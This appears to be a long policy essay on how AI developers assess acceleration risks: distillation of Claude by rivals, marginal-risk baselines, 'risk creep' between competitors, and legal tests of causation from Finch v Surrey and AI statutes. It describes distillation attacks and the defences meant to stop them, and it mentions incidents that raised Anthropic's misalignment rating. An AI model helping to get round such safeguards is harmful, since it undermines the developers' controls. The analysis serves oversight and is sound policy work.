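Anthropic's safety and competitive motives are hard to separate. In his review of the card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from building frontier models with Claude, but concedes that this may be more of a competitive stance than a safety measure. The safeguard costs Anthropic little because it affects few customers, and it holds back competitors, which most companies would like to do anyway. A later or quieter launch, which OpenAI's forecasters expected to reduce acceleration, would probably reduce sales.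 So the safeguard is good evidence that Anthropic will act on acceleration when it has little to lose, but weak evidence about what it would do if it had a lot to lose.

The safeguard also does not prevent several indirect effects. Rivals and investors could see what Fable could do as soon as it launched.

### What the August report added

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, covering events up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under the policy's schedule, the next one is due by mid-February 2027.

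According to Mowshowitz, the August section on acceleration lists more channels than the February report did. It now includes rivals' use of Claude in their own AI development. It also refers to the spread of Anthropic's internal research, where the February report referred to leaks of intellectual property. Research can spread without a leak in the usual sense, for example when employees change jobs. The point that showing what is possible and profitable attracts investment seems to have changed least.

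The main addition is a subsection on distillation. Anthropic uses "distillation attack" only for systematic, unauthorized copying that gets around its controls, such as regional limits on access to Claude. The term probably covers Cedar's use of thousands of accounts, but it might not cover a customer who used an ordinary account to train a model on Claude's answers, even if the effect on the field were similar.

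According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers an attack successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gains a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology by training on them. Anthropic has two main defenses. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. It also has a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrase many of the remarks Claude makes between tool uses, because an attacker could learn from the reasoning in them.

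Anthropic tested these defenses by using Cedar's method on its own models. It trained base models, which have not yet learned to act as assistants, on transcripts of real use and measured how much they improved. The defenses clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The paraphrasing apparently protected only Fable 5 at the time, and a bug weakened it on one of Anthropic's services for a few days after launch.

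This test comes closer to measuring an indirect effect than anything in the February section. It can measure how much a copier's model gains on a set of tasks, but not how many months the copier saves or what harm the copy does. The mixed result for biology is also a concern, because two of Anthropic's four priority threats are chemical and biological weapons.

Blocking distillation can also increase a direct risk, the theft of model weights. As Anthropic makes Claude harder to copy through the product, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The site ai.rud.is finds this trend in the report's own security appendix. An assessor who credits Alder with stopping Cedar should therefore also check whether Alder has protected its weights, now that Cedar has more reason to steal them.

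One incident in the report shows how easily a risk assessment can overlook indirect effects. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had obtained a key to several of its models. For about two weeks, the key had given them access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic discusses the incident in the chapter on biological weapons because the model was running without its biological classifiers. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors probably weren't making weapons, but says he would worry far more about distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of this one. A review of the logs for dangerous biology could easily miss someone collecting ordinary coding transcripts for that purpose.

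### Whether the risk is conceded and then set aside

Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic publishes these reports, but he complains that the August edition several times concedes a version of his objections and then "forgets that it conceded them and doesn't alter its conclusions". He is criticizing the report in general, but the point applies well to acceleration. After going through the channels, he remarks that this sounds like a risk and that Anthropic should perhaps think more about whether to take it. Anthropic still concludes, as it did in February, that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test.

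Anthropic sometimes lets a poorly measured concern change its conclusions. The Next Web reports that it raised its misalignment rating in August after incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its own arguments "likely still support" the lower one. It also corrected one of its February weapons ratings from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its biological classifiers had been off for some contractors for eleven months. It could make these changes because each threat already had a rating. Anthropic has never rated acceleration, so there is no rating to revise when new evidence about rivals appears.

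Anthropic responds to the criticism by arguing that operating at the frontier has benefits. In the August version of this argument, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, the company cites its delay of Mythos Preview, which it first gave only to organizations that protect important software. It also cites its refusal to cross its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws such as California's SB 53, its alignment research, and its openness about its own failures. Mowshowitz gives these some credit but finds them far short of what he had hoped for. He can see both sides of the argument, thinks a lot depends on Anthropic's future behavior, and notes that the company can't be objective about the question.

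The delay of Mythos Preview is probably the strongest evidence, because Anthropic held back a product it could have sold. But it did so because of the model's hacking ability, not the effect on rivals. Rivals still learned from the announcement that such a model was possible.

Some of the other benefits might remain if Anthropic were a few months behind the leaders. It could still support safety laws, publish its mistakes and do much of its alignment research, although Anthropic argues that building leading models gives it credibility and practical experience it would otherwise lack. To answer Mowshowitz, Anthropic would need to weigh only the benefits that depend on being at the frontier against the acceleration it causes by being there.

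Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, an internal model. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that it is specialized for research, that it is dangerous, or that releasing it would accelerate other developers. If the last reason played a part, Anthropic gave up more to avoid accelerating others than it did with the June safeguards. But the report also includes results from a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Rivals can't distill Model 2 without access to it, but they can still learn its score from the report.

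### Outside review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's chapter on automated research, but not its page on acceleration, with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk in that area. A reviewer would have had much less to test on the acceleration page, because the chapter at least contains an argument for a rating.

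The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review under Anthropic's policy since April 29, 2026, but The Next Web reports that the Trust didn't request one for the August edition. Anthropic did have Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents and messages, but a Claude model working for Anthropic isn't an outside reviewer. The Next Web lists three criticisms from that review, and none concerns acceleration.

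Users' complaints had the clearest effect of any outside scrutiny. After they objected to Fable's hidden safeguard, their complaints led Anthropic to change it within two days. Users could examine a stated percentage of traffic, a description of the method and a list of targeted tasks. The February page on acceleration offers no comparable detail.

### Results and search terms

The table below applies the four-step scale from the framework check to these documents. It covers the sections on acceleration for GPT-4 and the two risk reports, but only the card's section on new safeguards for Fable 5. The August column is based on the accounts by Mowshowitz and ai.rud.is.

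| | GPT-4 card, March 14, 2023 | February 2026 risk report | Fable 5 card, June 9, 2026 | August 14, 2026 risk report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | "acceleration risk", "forecasters" | "acceleration dynamics", "distilling" | "frontier LLM development", "distillation" | "acceleration dynamics", "distillation attack" |
| Demonstration effect | Estimated, as part of overall acceleration; only the direction is public | Mentioned, as proof of "commercial viability" | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
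| Imitation | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned, as the spread of research |
| Distillation | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned; classifiers look for attempts | Estimated in part, through tests of the defenses |
| Investment signal | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
| Haste | Estimated, as part of overall acceleration; only the direction is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; Mowshowitz adds it |
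| Rivals' use of the model as a tool | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned; a weaker model answers | Mentioned |

The scale fits the Fable card poorly. The rating "used in the decision" applies only when a different estimate could change what the developer does. Anthropic changed its product because of rivals' use of Claude but published no estimate, so the entry stays at "mentioned". In similar cases, assessors should record the developer's action next to the score.

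Keyword searches of these documents return many false hits. In the Fable card, "acceleration" also turns up a section on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. "Other developers" can turn up benchmark comparisons, and "other high-resource AI developers" appears in a discussion of the possibility that Claude undermines research at rival companies, which is a direct risk.

These four documents come from two companies. The latest cards from Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers, OpenAI's cards since GPT-4, and Anthropic's since Fable 5 need the same search. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, "fine-tuning" and "derivative models" are also useful search terms, because another developer can build directly on the model without collecting transcripts.

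## Choosing what to compare a model with

Most risk ratings in these documents depend on a baseline, usually an assumption about what an attacker would use without the model. Changing the baseline can cause a dangerous model to be rated harmless.

### One model against four baselines

The simplest baseline is a world with no AI. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic compared its models with what an attacker could do using search engines and textbooks.

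The tools available in a past year are a similar baseline that is easier to keep fixed. OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons compares a model with those of 2021. Anthropic uses 2023, and explained in May 2025 that it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating. A baseline without a date changes as tools improve. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework puts a model in the lowest tier for biological and similar weapons if it offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". That standard gets easier to meet whenever a search engine adds a better model.

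Developers use their own last model mainly to decide whether they need to test again. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better methods) of the last model it had fully assessed, or after six months of smaller improvements. Comparing with the last model assessed catches increases that build up over several releases. If Alder compared each model only with the one just before it, it could release five models in a row, each with three times the effective compute of the last, and reach 243 times the effective compute it started with, without a full assessment.

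The remaining baseline is rivals' current models. To see how much the choice of baseline matters, suppose Alder tests its new hacking model on volunteers with basic training, who have a week to break into a copy of a hospital's network. Alder splits them into five groups of 100, each with different tools. Its framework requires strong safeguards if at least 20 more people in 100 succeed with the new model than with the baseline. These numbers are invented.

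| Comparison group's tools | Successes in that group | Successes with Alder's new model | Difference | Strong safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 46 | 42 | Yes |
| Best models of 2023 | 11 | 46 | 35 | Yes |
| Alder's previous model | 38 | 46 | 8 | No |
| Birch's current model | 45 | 46 | 1 | No |

Alder's model performed the same in every row. An assessor who reads only "the model adds one success in 100" cannot tell that nearly half of the beginners got into the hospital.

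The difference between Alder's model and Birch's is also the least certain of the four relative to its size. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so a measured difference of 1 point is compatible with anything from a reduction of 13 to an increase of 15. The difference also depends on whether the volunteers used Birch's model with its safeguards on. If those safeguards work, perhaps only 15 people would succeed with the version Birch sells, and releasing Alder's model without safeguards would add 31 successes.

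A developer can avoid choosing a comparison by setting a threshold based only on what a model can do. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it, the first of its models to do so. This kind of threshold stays the same when rivals' models improve, but it doesn't measure how much attackers would gain from one more model with that capability.

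### How Anthropic's policy changed

In 2023, Anthropic deliberately excluded other companies' language models from the baseline it compared its own models with. It allowed itself to relax a model's safeguards if defenses improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not if the information was easier to find because of other companies' language models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and added that a catastrophic risk from other models wouldn't make the same risk from its own acceptable.

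*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), describes one exception. Anthropic might have loosened its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would have done so only in consultation with government authorities.

The 2023 policy also covered only damage that a model causes directly. Anthropic said that broader processes in which AI plays an indirect role were important but should be addressed elsewhere. So the policy didn't count Anthropic's effect on its rivals, just as it didn't let Anthropic use rivals' models to excuse its own.

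According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic changed one of those directions in October 2024 by adding a clause that was still in the May 2025 version. Under the clause, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

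That clause appeared in the same document as the 2023 baseline. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic used the baseline to judge whether a model was dangerous and the comparison with rivals to decide what to do about it. OpenAI combines the two in the same way. This is defensible as long as the developer publishes both results, because readers can then see that it has classed a model as dangerous and relaxed the safeguards anyway.

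The 2026 rewrite replaced the clause with a structure that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that the earlier policy committed it to bringing its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

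The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself depends on the threat. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers protect their models against even the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on how to reach that level of security. Anthropic could complete them and still fall well short of the recommendation.

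Anthropic no longer promises the most demanding safeguards unconditionally, so it no longer needs permission to lower safeguards in response to a rival. But it has added a commitment to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If Anthropic applies this candidly, readers should be able to tell when the total risk is large despite a small marginal risk.

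### What other developers have written

OpenAI had no clause about rivals in its first framework, from 2023. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI says it could adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It sets these conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
- it judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
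- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements". The statement comes from the announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), which gives the conditions in the next sentence, and the criticism would be stronger if it were aimed at those conditions. They are stricter than Anthropic's were in 2024. OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold, and it set no minimum for its own safeguards. But OpenAI judges for itself whether an adjustment would "meaningfully" increase the risk of severe harm, and it doesn't define that word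 with a number.

Google DeepMind considers how the value of its safeguards depends on whether others adopt them too. In February 2025 it wrote that it might adopt its protocols only if others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but the new version, which Williams and colleagues quote, still refers to certain mitigations "whose social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". Google DeepMind may also lower the level of security it recommends for a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable.

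This argument is fairly convincing for theft. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, securing Google's weights does little to stop that criminal. The argument is much less convincing for a safeguard that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide, because that protects the developer's own users even if no other company adopts it.

Meta's test is the most permissive of these if read literally. Meta's February 2025 framework sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model meets the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Alder and Birch both sell models that could guide the same attack. Neither model meets the threshold, because an attacker could use the other one instead, even though the attack couldn't happen without at least one of them. Williams and colleagues say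 it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Microsoft and Amazon refer to rivals less directly. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including "currently available open-weights models", and Amazon considers what it adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. One developer's release can therefore change another's baseline. If Meta releases a model's weights because the model doesn't uniquely enable anything, that model becomes part of Microsoft's baseline, and Microsoft's next model looks safer by comparison.

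### What a comparison with rivals has to establish

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The six are the companies above. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave much justification. Both essentially argued that stricter safeguards wouldn't reduce total risk much when a rival's model lacked them.

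Other industries rarely accept this argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. They found a partial precedent in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many others already hold may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. In European transport, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the state of the art, so the comparison sets a minimum level of safety rather than justifying a lower one. The EU's code of practice seems to let AI developers compare their models with open ones when choosing security measures against theft. It is less clear whether they may do so for other safety measures.

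For the argument to work, a developer has to get three judgments right:

1. The rival's model really has crossed the capability threshold.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

Developers struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have only the rival's published results, which can be exaggerated or come from different tests. Companies sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and this would help them judge a rival's model.

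Safeguards are harder to see from outside than capabilities. A rival may keep them confidential, and some, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, may not be visible in the model's behavior. A company that overlooks them will underestimate how safe its rival's model is and relax its own protections for no reason. Competitive pressure makes this mistake more likely. None of the frameworks explains how the company would make these judgments. Even if Alder had an 80% chance of getting each one right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time.

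Whether the total stays the same depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for it to stay the same: attackers must know about the rival's unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and get no extra help from using two models together. They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely to hold. For instance, an attacker may have used only Alder's model and never heard of Birch's, or Birch's model may be good at finding flaws and Alder's at writing the code to exploit them. The earlier estimate that Alder's model adds only 0.3 points to the risk from its rivals' models relies on most attackers being able to switch.

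The argument mostly fails for accidents and loss of control. If chatbots with weak safeguards harm some fraction of vulnerable users, a second such chatbot exposes more users to that harm. If one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, and higher if they can help each other.

### How small contributions add up

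Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm all make these judgments perfectly. Each releases one model a year, in that order, as long as the model adds no more than 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack, given everyone else's current models. The risk starts at 2.0%. Alder's model raises it to 2.3%. Birch takes 2.3% as its baseline and raises the risk to 2.6%. Cedar then raises it to 2.9%, and Elm to 3.2%.

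| Year | Risk at the start | What each developer reports adding | Risk at the end | Increase over the original 2.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.3 points | 3.2% | 1.2 points |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.3 points | 4.4% | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.3 points | 5.6% | 3.6 points |

The risk nearly tripled even though all twelve releases followed the rule and all twelve reports were accurate. A rule that limits each increase to a percentage of the existing risk is worse, because it lets each developer add more risk as other developers' models become more dangerous. Alder's first 0.3 points were 15% of the existing risk. If every developer may raise the current total by 15%, the total reaches 10.7% after three years, and the twelfth release alone adds 1.4 points.

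Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. They note that the Frontier Model Forum warned in June 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", and suggested that common industry practices might help. Alaga and Chen's workshop paper *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025) distinguishes the possible baselines, and Williams and colleagues cite it for the comparison with a past date. As the last column shows, comparing with a fixed date makes the rise visible, but it doesn't settle which of the four developers should have stopped. That depends on how to divide responsibility for a harm with several causes.

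Risk can also jump quickly. Suppose the yearly risk is 1.0% if Alder and Birch both keep their safeguards, 2.8% if one drops them, and 3.0% if both do. Once Birch has dropped its safeguards, Alder can correctly say that dropping its own adds only 0.2 percentage points. If Alder then drops them, Birch can correctly say that restoring its own would remove only 0.2 points. Each company can justify its weak safeguards by pointing to the other's, though together they could remove 2.0 points. If both had a clause like Anthropic's from 2024, each could drop its safeguards based on a forecast that the other was about to release an unguarded model, even if neither had dropped them yet.

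OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival would prevent this spiral, since Alder and Birch can't each be more protective than the other. But it wouldn't stop both of them from weakening their safeguards toward Cedar's level. If Cedar has almost no safeguards, Birch can keep slightly stronger ones than Cedar, and Alder slightly stronger ones than Birch, so the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

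So far, the examples have assumed that each developer would have released its models whatever the others did. Suppose instead that Birch and Cedar built their first-year models only because Alder's launch showed them that it was possible, while Elm would have released anyway. Without Alder, the risk at the end of the first year would have been 2.3%, not 3.2%. When Alder's second model raises the risk from 3.2% to 3.5%, Alder reports adding 0.3 percentage points, but it has added 1.2 points compared with a world in which it had released neither model.

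A company that takes its rivals' models as given when assessing its own leaves out any effect it had on those models. This error grows with the company's influence on its rivals, so it is probably largest for frontier companies.

An assessor can limit the problem by estimating risk against more than one baseline. Comparing with a fixed year shows how much the total risk has grown. Comparing with a world without the developer's own releases captures their indirect effects, though this is much harder to estimate. The comparison with rivals' current models is still worth reporting because it helps to predict the direct effects of one more release, but it isn't enough to base the decision on.

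### The developers' reply

Developers answer that restraint by one company may make things worse. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

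The argument could be right. In the earlier example, the yearly risk was 2.9% if Alder released its model and its rivals reacted, and 2.0% if Alder held it back and its rivals carried on as before. But if Alder held back, its customers and best researchers might move to Birch, which has weaker safeguards and could use the extra revenue to go faster. If that pushed the yearly risk to 3.1%, Alder would do less harm by releasing the model.

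This reply is also a claim about indirect effects, because it depends on how rivals, customers and investors would respond if Alder held back. The case against releasing likewise depends on how they would respond to the launch. A developer that relies on this reply can't fairly say that indirect effects are too uncertain to estimate. It should estimate them for both releasing and holding back, with equal care and skepticism.

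The reply also works better against some kinds of restraint than others. A company could plausibly lose its place at the frontier by halting development for a year, but probably not by keeping a classifier that blocks help with weapons. The clauses on rivals are mostly about safeguards like the classifier. Safeguards take money and time, and Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about falling behind, although this isn't written in any framework. But they also point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company with strong safeguards may be better prepared for regulation.

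If no company wants to act alone, the obvious remedy is to act together. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI also moved toward coordination in autumn 2026. At a company meeting reported in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "pacing the frontier" through collective action among labs, combined with government measures that change their incentives.

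The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* points out that agreement will be difficult. One difficulty is deciding what to limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that use perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If every company measured it on the same text, Alder would have a better idea of how capable Birch's model is but would still know nothing about Birch's safeguards.

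## Deciding which downstream effects to include

An assessor needs a rule for which downstream effects to include, because the consequences of Alder's launch continue indefinitely. If Birch builds a rival model, one of its engineers leaves to start another company, and that company causes a disaster ten years later, nobody would expect Alder's system card to cover it. But a card that covers only Alder's own customers also leaves out Cedar, which began training on Alder's answers within weeks of the launch. The assessor should choose the rule before seeing any estimates, because it is tempting to exclude effects whose estimates look bad.

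### Four possible tests

Foreseeability is probably the most familiar test. Under it, a developer counts an effect if a sensible person in its position would have expected it. Every channel passes. OpenAI asked forecasters about acceleration in 2023, and Anthropic listed most of the channels in its February report, so neither company could claim to be surprised. But the test excludes too little, because it is also foreseeable that someone will eventually do harm with a model influenced in some way by Alder's. The result also depends on how the effect is worded. "Some company will train on our answers" is close to certain, while "a criminal will attack a hospital with Cedar's model" is a guess.

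Under a much narrower test, a developer stops counting effects once another party makes a free choice. This excludes every channel, but it also excludes deliberate misuse by Alder's own customers, which safety frameworks count. A developer that applies the test to rivals but not to customers needs to give a reason.

The other two candidate criteria do distinguish between the channels. One is whether the causal link is strong enough to estimate, and the other is whether the developer could change the outcome.

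| Channel | Is the link strong enough to estimate? | What could the developer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration effect | Sometimes, mainly when the developer is clearly ahead | Launch later or more quietly |
| Imitation | Weakly, because rivals' own research gives similar results | Publish less about methods |
| Distillation | Fairly well, from account logs and training experiments | Block accounts, hide the model's reasoning |
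| Investment signal | Weakly for one release, better for several years of releases | Little, if it must publish its revenue |
| Haste | Weakly, because rivals rarely announce the tests they skip | Launch later, or give rivals less reason to hurry |
| Rivals' use of the model as a tool | Fairly well, because the developer sees the requests | Refuse or weaken help with AI development |

Both tests are open to abuse. If Alder may leave out effects it can't estimate, it has a reason not to investigate them. Whether it can change the outcome depends on which options it considers. With safeguards alone, Alder can hinder Cedar but not Birch, but if it can also delay or cancel the launch, it has some influence over every channel. Alder should consider all of these options, because the assessment is supposed to inform the decision about whether and when to release.

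### What AI law requires

A developer could skip this problem if the law settled it, but the main AI laws leave it largely open.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a foreseeability test. *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain (the businesses that supply, adapt and use a model). *Recital 110*, which helps to interpret that definition, refers to "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and security. Harm through Cedar arguably fits the definition, because Cedar is a customer, though a dishonest one. Birch buys nothing from Alder, so harm through Birch fits only if "value chain" means something like "the whole industry".

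Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a developer identifies the systemic risks "stemming from the model", estimates the probability and severity of each, and goes ahead only if it finds them acceptable. The estimates may be in words rather than numbers. So if Alder identified acceleration as a systemic risk, it would have to estimate that risk and use the result in its decision. Doing both is the top step of the scale used above for frameworks.

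Whether Alder has to identify it is less clear. The code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's capabilities, tendencies, vulnerability to theft and interactions with other AI models, but not distillation or competition between developers. However, the list is explicitly not exhaustive, and it includes "release and distribution strategies", which could cover the timing and publicity of a launch.

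A separate provision of the code partly covers imitation. Developers must give the EU's AI Office the information it needs to understand whether a model materially changes the "systemic risk landscape". Examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, more efficient architectures, and techniques that make it easier to spread training over many sites. Birch might copy discoveries like these. But Alder only has to describe the discovery to the AI Office, without estimating how many months Birch would gain, and the code doesn't require it to tell the public.

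The code is fairly strict about comparisons with other models. A developer can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", but it needs detailed knowledge of that reference model, including the weights if another company built it. The reference model's own risks must also be acceptable, so Alder couldn't use a dangerous rival model as its reference. The rule on theft is looser. The code requires no security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. If Cedar published its weights, this rule would let every developer with a weaker model drop those protections, which would be an indirect effect of Cedar's release.

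California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with the same "materially contribute" wording as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and with similar thresholds for deaths and damage. The harm must involve "a frontier model" doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, but the statute doesn't say that this must be the developer's own model. Read literally, it could cover an attack with Birch's model. The rest of the law suggests a narrower reading, since developers must set thresholds for their models' capabilities, and Birch's reaction isn't a capability of Alder's model. Harm through Cedar is more plausibly covered, because Alder's answers went into the model that did the damage.

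The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, contained a more explicit test. It would have attributed harm by an intervening person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through different design, security or safety procedures. Cedar might meet all three conditions, but Birch would probably fail the third, since no design change stops a rival from learning that something is possible. The June version also treated some expensive distilled models as frontier models, which would have put duties on Cedar as well as Alder. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, she and the legislature had agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, so the June text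 is now more useful as a model for a rule than as a guide to compliance.

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals, none of which has become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the treatment of rivals would depend on how the regulator judged applications. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for the unintended actions of their own models, but not for those of Birch's models. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could slow a race without anyone having to determine who sped it up.

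### Oil wells in Surrey

Courts have argued about the same problem in environmental law for decades. In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered a company's plan to produce oil from six wells for 20 years. The law required an assessment of the project's significant "direct and indirect" effects on the climate. The company counted only the gases released at the site, about 141,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and called the effect negligible. Burning the oil would release about 10.6 million tonnes, 75 times as much.

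By three votes to two, the UK Supreme Court rejected the company's arguments that the burning would happen elsewhere, that the site's operators wouldn't control it, and that other regulations would deal with it. An AI developer might also make these arguments. The court found that the operators did control the emissions, because nobody could burn oil that they left in the ground. It also found that a council that expects other regulators to prevent a harm must still describe the harm, so that the public can judge whether the expectation is reasonable.

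The judges also rejected the lower court's test, which left each council to decide whether there was a "sufficient causal connection" between the well and the emissions. Two councils could have given opposite answers on identical facts. A safety framework that covered "sufficiently direct" consequences would have the same defect.

Kimblin (2025) explains in *The Downstream Effects of Finch* that the court in *Finch* didn't have to choose between three tests of causation, because both sides agreed that someone would inevitably burn the oil. The weakest test is met if the effect would not have happened "but for" the project. The strongest is met only if the project is both necessary and sufficient for the effect. The middle test comes from an earlier case, in which a stranger opened the unlocked tap of a diesel tank and the diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the tank's owner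 had caused the pollution, because interference of that kind is an ordinary occurrence and only an extraordinary act would have broken the causal link.

The diesel test is a sensible fix to the free-choice test. It is now ordinary for a company to copy another's model through its public service, given the thousands of fraudulent accounts at Anthropic, and for a rival to move staff onto a project that has just worked elsewhere. It would be extraordinary, at least for now, for a government to bomb a data center in response to Alder's launch.

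*Finch* doesn't require anyone to assess conjecture. A developer may leave out an effect if there is too little evidence for a reasoned conclusion that it is likely, although the UK Supreme Court noted that this isn't the same as finding the effect unlikely. The court contrasted oil with steel, which has so many uses that the emissions from whatever people make with it depend on "innumerable decisions" by others. A steelworks therefore needn't assess those emissions.

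An AI model is more like steel than oil, because what happens after Birch learns from Alder's launch depends on Birch's budget, engineers, safeguards and customers. But some early links in the chain may be predictable even when the last one isn't. The same standard of evidence determines both whether an assessment must start and how far it must go. Alder could therefore estimate how much sooner Birch will have a hacking model and stop there, without inventing a number for attacks on hospitals.

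The case also bears on the argument that somebody else would have done it anyway. Oil companies say that if they leave oil in the ground, others will pump more. The UK Supreme Court cited a United Nations report's estimate that each barrel left undeveloped in one region means 0.2 to 0.6 fewer barrels burned worldwide. A rough application of that range to the Surrey wells gives a net effect of 2.1 to 6.4 million tonnes. Even the low end is 15 times the figure the company reported, so replacement by other producers greatly reduces the effect but doesn't make it negligible.

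A High Court judge later applied *Finch* to a coal mine in Cumbria. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Cumbria Coal Mine Permission Quashed on Four Grounds*, he held that a developer who claims its coal will replace other coal must provide evidence, and that a developer who claims two effects cancel out must give full information on both. AI developers make similar claims when they say that a rival was about to release the same model, or that the safety benefits of a launch offset the acceleration. By this standard, neither claim should count for much without an estimate of both effects.

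### A railway in Utah

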